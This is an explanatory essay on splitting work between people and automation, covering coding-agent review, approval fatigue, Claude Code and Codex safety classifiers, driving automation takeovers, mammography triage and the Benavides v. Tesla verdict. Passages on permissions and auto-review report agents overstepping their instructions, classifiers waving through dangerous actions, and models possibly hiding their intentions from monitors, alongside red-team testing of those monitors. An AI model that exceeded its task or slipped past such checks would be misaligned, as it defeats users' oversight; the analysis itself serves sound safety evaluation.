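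The reverse arrangement, in which a person writes the code and a model reviews it, gets less attention, although it avoids several of the problems with reviewing agents' code. In GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI*, developers who ran an automated review before opening a pull request cut the back-and-forth with reviewers by about a third. This figure comes from interviews by the company that sells the tool. The review mostly removed small faults, such as missing tests, and GitHub says that models still handle design trade-offs poorly. The drawback is that a person still has to write the code, which is what most teams adopt agents to avoid.

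The table of missed defects suggests that teams using agents to check other agents should add a check that fails differently, such as a compiler or tests that a person derived from the specification. Sumner's port of Bun had both, and its test suite predated the agents, so their misreadings could not have affected it. A team without such a suite gets less protection from the same set-up.

### Why approving each action turns into habit

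An ask-first setting, where the agent changes nothing without a person's consent, can be less safe than it seems. A developer may answer a hundred requests in a day, nearly all of them harmless. Because reading them carefully almost never changes her answer, after a while she presses "approve" without reading. This resembles the experiment in which viewers missed most road hazards when hazards were rare, with the added irritation that each request interrupts her and stops the work until she responds.

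Anthropic first reported that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of permission requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. It also reported that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so the same people can be critical when asked about something they understand and care about. But a user may reject a plan merely because she prefers another approach, so her rejection doesn't show that she would notice a dangerous plan.

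If 97% of requests are safe, a perfectly attentive person will approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence of it. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

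Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers caught six of the 116 it let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. The testers refused about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. People and classifiers can evidently miss the same commands too, although the 5% figure is based on only six refusals.

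The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database and may have been less careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated checks. This comparison is limited because users chose their own setting and a model did the grading. The evidence that people approve dangerous commands is stronger than the evidence on how much safer automated checks are.

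People also avoid permission requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had given Codex standing permission for a very broad class of commands. GitHub normally requires a person to approve automated workflows before they run on Copilot's changes, because the workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. But administrators can turn this requirement off, since waiting for approval slows the work (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). A milder rule may protect people better if they would switch off a strict one.

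### What Auto-review changed

Before OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026, Codex users had two main choices. In the default mode, Codex worked inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it could edit certain files and run local commands, and it asked the user before doing anything outside. In full access mode, the environment placed no restrictions on it. Auto-review keeps the sandbox, but a separate agent, rather than the user, reviews Codex's requests to act outside it. That agent considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effect of the action.

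Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. In the default mode, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the refused cases, and in the other three it stopped and asked the user. A person who gets three questions instead of 720 is much more likely to read them.

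The reviewing agent approves about 99% of requests, an even higher rate than Claude Code's users. But in OpenAI's tests on artificial examples, it refused 90.3% of the actions in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its task. The approval rate alone is a very poor measure of how well a checker works, so someone has to insert known bad cases and count how many it stops.

Auto-review doesn't cover what happens inside the sandbox, and OpenAI's testers found cases in which it wrongly approved an action. Trębacz and colleagues say it does not guarantee security or protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

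Anthropic's auto mode works on the same principle, using a classifier to check Claude's actions. Since 14 August 2026 it has been the default for new sessions on Claude Code's individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In early tests it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

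Someone also has to test the checker. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks and shared some of them with Anthropic. It kept a separate set that Anthropic never saw and used that set to test the improved version. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Without the separate set, nobody could have known whether Anthropic had improved the classifier in general or only fixed the cases it knew about.

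### Whether checking costs as much as doing

Developers sometimes object that by the time they have understood an agent's change well enough to approve it, they could have written it themselves, and sometimes they are right. Suppose a change takes two hours to write and 40 minutes to review. A team that already requires a colleague's review spends 160 minutes on it. With an agent, the developer might spend 15 minutes on the request, and then she and a colleague would each review the result for 40 minutes, for a total of 95. But if the change is so tangled that each review takes 100 minutes, using the agent only reduces the total from 220 minutes to 215.

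The objection is strongest when recognizing a good answer is as hard as producing one. The researchers who rejected the agents' papers, for example, had already worked on the same questions. The objection is weakest when a quick test can show whether the answer is right. The test for the customer from Madrid runs in seconds, however long the code took to write.

A team can also check less without dropping the second person. SLSA suggests that reviewers focus on properties relevant to security rather than on variable names. At the shop, the developer could confirm that the change does what she meant while her colleague checks only permissions and payments. Anthropic's classifier saves effort by running a slower second pass only on the actions that a fast first pass flags. The first pass wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second reduces that to 0.4%, but it also clears some actions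 that really were dangerous.

Sometimes the main drawback of a second approval is delay. G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* reprints a stricter NIST control that requires two authorized people to approve a privileged command before it runs. NIST tells organizations to weigh the risk of requiring two approvals when the public needs an immediate response. An engineer who has to roll back a faulty release at midnight should not have to wake a colleague first, and a driver who sees a stopped car ahead has to brake without asking anyone. The shop can reserve its second approval for actions that can wait and that it could not undo, such as deleting customer records or emailing every past customer.

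## Is it safer to divide the work into routine cases and exceptions?

A split by case divides a whole task so that the machine does the routine cases and people do the exceptions. The shop divides approvals in the same way when it lets ordinary actions through and requires a second person's approval only for those it could not undo. With this split, nobody has to watch the routine cases, which people do badly. But the machine has to recognise each exception and hand it over in time, and nobody is watching to catch its failures.

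### Two axes in one set of levels

J3016 covers both kinds of split. Its levels combine two separate factors, the system's role and its operating conditions, so SAE International says an accurate description of a feature needs both its level and its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is meant to work.

A system's automation level may not reflect how hard its job is. Driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on enclosed routes with few obstacles. A Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather has a much harder job, despite its lower level.

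Level 2 automation divides driving mainly by subfunction, since the driver still watches the road while the system is on. Levels 3 and 4 divide it mainly by conditions, since the system does all the driving in the conditions it is designed for and the person does all of it elsewhere. A Level 3 system still needs the person to take over when it reaches its limits, whereas a Level 4 system can stop the car safely by itself.

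In SAE International's example of a Level 3 motorway feature, the system has to recognise exceptions itself. It relies on visible lane lines. When they fade for a short stretch, it keeps going by using a digital map and the vehicle ahead. When they later disappear for longer, it alerts the person to take over. She may be reading instead of watching the lines, as she would have been at Level 2, so her safety depends on the system distinguishing a brief gap from one that requires her to take over.

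### How long a driver needs to take over

SAE International expects a Level 3 system to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after it asks the person to take over, but doesn't give a number. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants, that measured how long drivers took to respond. The time ran from the alert, or from the critical event if there was no alert, to the driver's first intervention. The 520 mean times averaged 2.72 seconds overall, 2.80 seconds at Level 3 and above, and 2.14 seconds at Level 2.

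Several seconds may not be enough, despite these figures. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because people take longer when they have more time. The highest mean came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which nobody needed to hurry. Means also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions are the outliers. Participants in *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction* took 3.98 seconds on average, but the slowest took 16.30.

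Drivers also need time to regain control of the car after they first intervene. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers reacted after 3.12 seconds on average and then needed another 3.89 seconds to regain control. In the slowest case, this second phase took 21.20 seconds.

The two averages add up to seven seconds, which is also how much warning experiments commonly give distracted drivers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found evidence that seven seconds may be too short. The studies it compared recommend 5 to 15 seconds, depending on the situation. More warning is not always better, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm.

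To give a longer warning, the system must detect trouble from further away. A car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds at 130 km/h, and about 170 metres at 60 km/h. Some exceptions, such as a lorry shedding its load just ahead, allow no such warning at any speed, so a Level 3 system has to deal with them itself.

What the driver is doing also affects how quickly she responds. In studies that directly compared drivers with and without a handheld device, Zhang and colleagues found that those with one took 1.33 seconds longer to respond. According to MarkLines, an automotive information service, United Nations rules on automated lane keeping require the car to switch off any built-in display the driver is using for something else when it asks her to take over, but this doesn't stop her from finishing a message on her phone. Almost all the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used simulators,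 where a slow response can't injure anyone, and only five used real cars.

If the driver never responds, the car may stop in its lane and turn on its hazard lights. This is better than continuing to drive beyond the system's limits, but it leaves a stopped car in a traffic lane, like the Honda in San Antonio.

Carmakers have made the exceptions easier to handle by keeping the routine cases narrow. BMW's Level 3 system worked only on motorways, at up to 60 km/h. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that BMW planned to drop it from the 7 Series in April 2026, because the technology was expensive and drivers could use it in few situations. Mercedes-Benz had raised its own system's limit to 95 km/h in Germany, but S&P Global (2026) expected Mercedes to drop the system from two updated models as well. According to WardsAuto, the new S-Class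 gets a "Level 2++" system instead in the United States, although Mercedes is also developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph. Without Level 3, drivers of these cars have to keep watching the road.

### How a model decides which cases to pass on

A machine's coverage is the share of cases it keeps. Many models attach a confidence score to each answer, so a designer can have the model keep the cases that score above some threshold and pass the rest to people. Raising the threshold lowers coverage but usually lowers the error rate on the cases the model keeps. The figures below are invented.

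| Minimum confidence | Cases the model keeps, out of 10,000 | Errors among them | Error rate on accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |
| 90% | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |
| 99% | 5,000 | 10 | 0.2% |

The last column can make a high threshold look better than it is. With a threshold of 90%, the model passes 2,000 cases to people, and it would have got 320 of those wrong. Passing them on reduces total errors only if people get fewer than 320 wrong, and these cases are likely to be difficult for people too.

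Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, take the person's accuracy into account. In their method, called learning to defer, "pass this to the expert" is one more answer that the model can choose, and it learns when to choose it from examples that include the expert's own answers. If all errors are equally bad and asking the expert costs nothing, the best rule is to defer case x when

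P(person is right | x) > P(model is right | x)

Suppose the shop's model is 70% likely to classify an unusual product correctly for tax, while the staff are 60% likely to. The model should keep the case, even though its answer is uncertain. If the model is 90% likely to settle a refund dispute correctly and the staff are 97% likely to, it should pass the dispute to them. A rule that passes on only the cases where the model is less than 80% likely to be right would do the opposite in both cases.

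The method needs records of how people decided similar cases, and those records can go out of date. If the staff now have twice as many disputes to settle, or have lost practice, they may no longer be right 97% of the time.

### Counting the exceptions that nobody examines

Suppose the shop receives 10,000 refund requests, of which 500 are exceptions that a person should see, such as likely fraud. The system's router, which sorts the cases, catches 90% of the exceptions and wrongly refers 2% of the routine requests to a person.

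- Exceptions sent to people: 500 × 0.90 = 450
- Routine requests sent to people: 9,500 × 0.02 = 190
- Total sent to people: 640
- Exceptions that nobody examines: 500 − 450 = 50

People now look at 6.4% of the requests, and about 70% of those are real exceptions. But the machine handles 50 other exceptions as if they were routine.

That may still be safer than having someone watch everything. If the staff recognise 95% of the exceptions they receive, they catch about 428 of the 500. A person watching all 10,000 requests would have to catch 86% of the exceptions to do as well. That is a lot to expect when only one request in twenty is exceptional, given how often people miss rare hazards in road scenes. But if the router caught only 60% of the exceptions, 200 would go unexamined, and watching everything could easily be better.

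The shop can also set the router to refer more requests to people. If it caught 98% of the exceptions but wrongly referred 10% of the routine requests, people would examine 1,440 requests and only ten exceptions would be missed. The right setting depends on how much harm a missed exception does. Paying a few fraudulent refunds may be cheaper than checking 800 more requests, but a hospital would probably accept the extra checks to find 40 more cancers.

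### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A large trial there, MASAI, tested using AI to sort the mammograms. An AI system scored those of about 53,000 women from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The researchers randomly assigned women to this group or to a control group of about the same size, which had the usual two readings.

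It is hard to find out what any such sorting missed. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, checked for missed cases using interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one, or within two years if no further screening is due. Some of these cancers were visible on the mammogram, while others grew later. Because the women were randomly assigned to the groups, a clearly higher rate in the AI group would have suggested that the sorting was missing cancers.

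| Measure | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rates come from HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), and the other figures come from Epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support increased cancers detected at screening by 29% and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

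The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not worse than double reading by more than a set margin, and it did. The 12% reduction in interval cancers reported in headlines could easily be due to chance, since the rates correspond to roughly 82 women in one group and 93 in the other. The evidence of improvement is better for sensitivity, where the difference was statistically significant.

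MASAI's design was also more cautious than a full split by case, because a radiologist still read every mammogram and the AI decided only which ones got a second reading. If the shop did the same, a person would still look at each of the 50 exceptions that its router missed, and might recognise some of them. But replacing two readings with one can save at most half the work, so the 44% reduction is already close to the limit. Saving much more would require letting AI clear some women without a radiologist reading their mammograms, which MASAI did not test.

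### Agents that stop and ask

Coding agents can decide for themselves which work to continue with and which to ask a person about. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than people interrupted it on the most complex tasks. The software company Cosmic gives the figures for those tasks as 16.4% of turns for questions and 7.1% for interruptions, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

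Anthropic also grouped the reasons for stopping:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or explain a technical point it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other clues to a problem | 21% | Claude was taking too long, had got stuck or was doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
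| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude asks more questions on harder tasks, which is encouraging but doesn't show that it asks the right ones. Similarly, in the refund example, we couldn't tell from the router's 640 referrals alone how many were exceptions, or how many exceptions it missed. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

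When a person interrupts Claude to correct it or supply missing context, Claude may have carried on when it should have asked. But these interruptions cover only the mistakes somebody noticed, and noticing them requires watching the agent, which dividing the work into routine cases and exceptions is supposed to make unnecessary.

Experienced users seem to keep watching. They let Claude run without approving each action in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But they also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions in advance to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. It also mentions that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

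In other agents built on Claude, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex ones. This is harder to reconcile with a split between routine cases and exceptions, because one would expect people who handle the exceptions to be more involved in complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. Both figures may be too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

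All these measurements date from late 2025 and early 2026, before Claude Code's automated checks became the default for many users. Newer models may ask more or less often.

### Exceptions that look routine

A router can refer a case to a human only if it flags the case as unusual. The agent that misread the discount-code specification had no reason to ask which time zone the team meant, because it took the time zone of the customer's home address as the obvious answer. A higher confidence threshold would not have helped if the agent was confidently wrong.

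MASAI dealt with this by keeping one reader for every case and following up the outcomes. A shop that can't have someone check every case can check a random sample of those the machine handled alone. In the refund example, the machine handles 9,360 requests alone, including the 50 missed exceptions. A random sample of 500 would contain two or three of them on average, with about a 6% chance of containing none. The sample would catch few of the missed exceptions, but it would give the shop a rough idea of how many there are, and repeated samples would show whether the number is growing.

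Sampling works only if the person checking can recognise an exception. If fraudulent requests look ordinary, she will miss them too, and the shop will learn of them only when a bank or a customer complains. The shop therefore also needs to trace complaints back to the requests that the machine approved.

Designers can also narrow the range of routine cases, as the German carmakers did with their speed limits. This reduces the variety of exceptions the machine can meet, but it also makes the machine less useful.

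### People who see only the hard cases

When the machine takes the routine cases, people get a steady supply of difficult ones. This helps them stay attentive, because someone who finds a real exception in seven out of ten referrals has good reason to read each one carefully. But the work may be more tiring, and they may forget what a normal case looks like. A clerk who sees only suspicious refunds, for example, could start to suspect ordinary ones too.

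The clerk may also lose skills she used to practise on the easy cases. In MASAI, the radiologists still saw ordinary mammograms, which should help them remember what normal tissue looks like, although each may now read fewer. If the shop split the work entirely by case, it would have to deliberately give the clerk some routine requests to maintain her skills. The 190 routine requests that the router refers by mistake already give her some of this practice.

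Drivers face a different problem, because they may hardly ever have to take over. Zhang and colleagues found that people responded a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment, so practice evidently helps, at least for a short time. A driver who last took over eight months ago may respond more like someone doing it for the first time, and carmakers can't easily create real exceptions for her to practise on.

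### Cases that arrive without their history

Someone who takes over a case halfway through has to work out what has already happened, often in little time, whereas a person who handled it from the start already knows. If a self-driving system stops driving while the driver is watching a film, she has to work out where the other cars are, how fast she is going and why the system stopped.

One remedy is to give the driver more time when she needs it. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long she will take, using cues such as where she is looking and whether her hands are free, and then add a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended warning exceeded the average takeover time by about six seconds. They say such adaptive warnings still need testing, and a car that underestimated how long a drowsy driver needed could be worse than one with a generous fixed warning.

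An agent can include some of the history in its question. If it asks "Which time zone should apply to travelling customers, home or current?", the developer can answer without reading the code. Claude most often stopped to offer choices of this kind. They save the developer time but limit her to what the agent chose to mention. If the shop has already promised customers that codes expire at midnight where they bought them, neither option is right, and she will notice only if she knows about the promise.

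Dividing a task into routine cases and exceptions suits work that can stop safely until someone is ready to take over. A developer can open the log, look at the code and leave a coding agent's question until the next morning while the agent waits, but a driver who has to take over from an automated car can't put it off like that.

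## How do courts divide fault between the driver and the manufacturer?

When a Level 2 car hits someone because its driver was not watching, a court has to decide who pays for the harm. J3016 gives the driver the duty to watch, but the roles it defines are technical, not legal. A jury can therefore agree that the driver had the whole duty to watch and still make the manufacturer pay part of the damages. A Miami jury did this in August 2025 in *Benavides v. Tesla*. According to Insurance Journal, it was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

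### What a jury has to decide

Suppose the driver of the motorway car reads a message while lane centring is on and hits a stopped van. The van's owner can sue her for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. He has a strong case because a careful driver would have been looking at the road.

He can also sue the carmaker. Under strict product liability, which applies in Florida and many other US states, he doesn't have to prove that the carmaker was careless. He has to prove that the car was defective and that the defect was a substantial cause of his injury. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom's main ruling before the Benavides trial, sets out Florida's two tests for a defective design:

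- **Consumer expectations.** The car did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect.
- **Risk and utility.** A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out made the car unreasonably unsafe.

A well-designed car can still be defective if its warnings are inadequate. However, a manufacturer does not have to warn people about a danger that is obvious or that the user already knows about.

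Misuse by the driver doesn't automatically excuse the carmaker. The consumer-expectations test covers any use the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, and every carmaker can foresee that some drivers will look at their phones. But Florida law doesn't require a foolproof car or make manufacturers pay for every accident involving their products.

Under comparative fault, a jury that blames both the driver and the manufacturer assigns each a percentage of the fault. In Florida, each pays only their own percentage of the compensation. The jury can also award punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim, but Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In cases about car defects, Florida courts ask whether the manufacturer showed a reckless disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter.

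### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was approaching a T-junction with a stop sign on Card Sound Road, a rural road with one lane in each direction. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him use it there.

On such roads, Autopilot limited the speed to 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. The car kept steering, and 66 seconds before the crash the display showed a message that the cruise control would not brake. Tesla and the victims' lawyers disagreed about what else pressing the accelerator had disabled, particularly whether automatic emergency braking could still work.

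McGee was on the phone to an airline, trying to book a flight, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. He dropped the phone and reached down to the floor for it. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not warn him or brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash, without recording a reason. The Tesla drove through the junction and pushed the Tahoe into two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

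McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance that takes about 11 seconds to cover at 62 mph.

Tesla's records showed that he often failed to pay attention. In three months of owning the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shuts off after the driver ignores its warnings. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. He had received one strikeout on this trip and was one warning chime away from a second.

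### What went to the jury

McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, so only Tesla faced a trial. Tesla first asked Judge Bloom to reject the remaining claims, which a judge can do when no reasonable jury could find for the other side. She dismissed the manufacturing defect claim because no evidence showed that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design, and the negligent misrepresentation claim because the victims themselves had not relied on anything Tesla said. The claims of defective design and inadequate warning went to the jury.

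The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three technologies that the victims' lawyers said the car should have had: a system to block Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

Blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads was clearly possible in 2019. The victims' lawyers pointed out that General Motors already restricted Super Cruise this way, and that the NTSB had recommended such limits to Tesla and other carmakers in 2017. Tesla replied that under SAE's J3016 guidance, the driver of a Level 2 car decides when to use its features. That is correct, but it doesn't show that leaving the choice to the driver was safe.

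It is less certain that a block would have prevented the crash. McGee would have had to steer, which would have made it harder to search the floor for a phone. But the victims' experts conceded that he might have been distracted anyway, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot.

The evidence on driver monitoring seems stronger, because Tesla had a record of its own system failing to change McGee's behaviour. Alan Moore, one of the victims' experts, suggested disabling Autosteer for a week after three forced shut-offs. McGee had 23 forced shut-offs in three months, so he would have spent much of that time without it. Another expert, Mary Cummings, thought the changes Tesla made in a 2023 recall would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot on the day of the crash.

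The argument about braking was weaker. Tesla said it had designed automatic emergency braking to respond to a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not to the side of a parked one. Moore never stated conclusively that the brakes should have come on.

The dispute about warnings depended on which danger Tesla had to warn about. Tesla said everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without watching the road. Judge Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which might be less obvious. She pointed to the name "Autopilot", to public claims by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that the system was safer than a human driver, and to a survey Tesla had commissioned in Germany. In that survey, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself, which she called a significant number.

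McGee's testimony supported both sides. He said he had known that it was his job, not the car's, to notice a stop sign. He also said that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and that he expected it to stop for a parked car. A driver can hold both beliefs, accepting responsibility for watching the road while still expecting the car to brake if he misses something.

McGee had not read the manual, which in Florida normally defeats a claim that its warnings were inadequate. The judge let the claim continue because Cummings had testified that the manual, available only electronically, was hard to access. She also ruled that the messages on the car's display might not count as warnings, since they told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel without mentioning injury or death. Better warnings probably would not have made a difference. The victims' lawyers themselves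 cited McGee's testimony that he would probably have expected the car to stop even if he had read the manual.

### The verdict and its arithmetic

On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The total compensation was about $129 million. Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, reports that $59 million of this was for Benavides's parents, which leaves about $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share was:

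- Benavides family: 0.33 × $59 million = $19.47 million
- Angulo: 0.33 × $70 million = $23.10 million
- Compensation from Tesla: $42.57 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of $242.57 million. Tesla had earlier refused a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025).

The percentages express how the jury compared the two parties' blame, not how much each physically contributed to the crash. There would have been no crash if McGee had looked up, and probably none if the car had refused to run Autopilot for him that day. No formula could show that 33% was more accurate than 25% or 40%.

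The punitive award may reflect Tesla's handling of the crash data as well as the car's design. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted data from the crash. Tesla said that its failure to hand over the evidence earlier was a mistake and not deliberate. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in October 2025, after the verdict, Judge Bloom sanctioned the company for "willful" violations. Tesla had told the victims' lawyers that certain data did not exist, but an independent researcher had recovered it.

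### The appeal

Four weeks after the verdict, Tesla (2025) filed a motion asking for judgment in its favour, a new trial or lower damages. It argued that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries, that the car was not defective, and that the jury should not have heard Musk's statements or evidence about dissimilar crashes. In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida (No. 26-10858).

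In a July 2026 brief, the Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups argue that the missing technologies were not standard in 2019 and that ordinary consumers would not have expected them. They also argue that automatic braking for objects outside the lane could have made the car brake for hazards that weren't there. These points are reasonable, and the last matches Ford's explanation of why its cruise control ignores some stationary vehicles. But the groups also describe McGee as steering with one hand while he looked for his phone. According to Judge Bloom's pre-trial order, the car was steering, which is the main reason McGee could reach for the phone for so long.

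The business groups warn that such verdicts act as an "innovation tax" that will keep safer products off the market. This argument is more persuasive for emergency braking than for automated steering, which had no proven safety benefit in the IIHS studies. If the same is true of Tesla's system, verdicts that make carmakers more cautious about where they let drivers use it would do little to reduce safety.

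The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, challenges only the punitive damages. It says that Florida courts have almost eliminated such awards in car-defect cases, and that they don't fit a case tried only on strict liability, where the jury did not have to find Tesla careless. It adds that the car met industry standards, that Tesla had taken steps to reduce misuse, and that the jury put most of the blame on McGee.

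This may be Tesla's best argument, because a Florida appeals court had already accepted much of it. In *Tesla v. Banner*, in February 2025, that court refused to allow a claim for punitive damages over another Autopilot crash, finding that the features were state of the art and complied with industry standards. Judge Bloom replied that *Banner* was at an earlier stage and lacked the evidence in her case that Tesla knew of the danger, that other manufacturers had avoided it, and that Tesla could have done the same. The Eleventh Circuit can decide that these differences matter without deciding whether the car was defective.

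The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla. They want the court to overturn the verdict or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes, which they say is Florida's legal maximum. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that the US Constitution allows no more than an equal amount. The possible results differ widely:

| What the appeals court does | Punitive damages | Total Tesla pays |
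|---|---|---|
| Upholds the whole verdict | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Limits punitive damages to three times the compensation | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Limits them to the same amount as the compensation | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| Removes them | None | $42.57 million |
| Decides that Tesla is not liable | None | Nothing |

The court could also order a new trial. Tesla has argued that it deserves one if the evidence fails to support even one of the theories the jury could use. The weak argument about warnings could therefore put the whole verdict at risk, even if the evidence on driver monitoring is sound.

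In September 2026, the Benavides family and Angulo answered Tesla's appeal, saying the jury had heard enough to conclude that McGee had a misleading picture of Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In a further filing reported on 9 November, Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026). The appeal was still undecided at that point.

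### Cases that ended differently

Tesla won two trials in California in 2023. In April, a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a kerb on a city street with Autopilot on. Tesla pointed out that its manual warned against using the system there. In October, a Riverside County jury found no manufacturing defect in the Model 3 of Micah Lee, who died after it left a motorway and hit a tree. Lee had been drinking, and Tesla disputed that Autopilot was on.

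The jury in the case over Lee's fatal crash cleared Tesla by nine votes to three, the narrowest majority that can decide a civil case in California, although Marquette University Law School says the jury had no trouble clearing the company. Lee's family claimed that his car had malfunctioned, whereas the Benavides family in Miami claimed that Tesla's design let an inattentive driver keep using Autopilot, even if everything worked as intended.

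Who is suing also matters. Hsu was driving her own car, so jurors who blamed the driver could award her nothing. Benavides and Angulo were standing beside a parked car and had no part in the driving, so jurors could blame McGee for most of the crash and still want Tesla to pay the victims something. Florida law has since made this difference larger. Under a 2023 rule, people who are more than 50% at fault for their own injuries generally recover nothing. If McGee had been the injured person and such a rule had applied, his 67% share of the fault would have left him with nothing from Tesla.

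Many cases never reach a verdict. Just before trial, Tesla settled a suit over the death of Walter Huang, who had been playing a game on his phone when his car hit a concrete barrier. It settled at least four more Autopilot cases in the six months after the Benavides verdict, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would cost more and bring out embarrassing documents. A settlement therefore doesn't show how a jury would have divided the fault.

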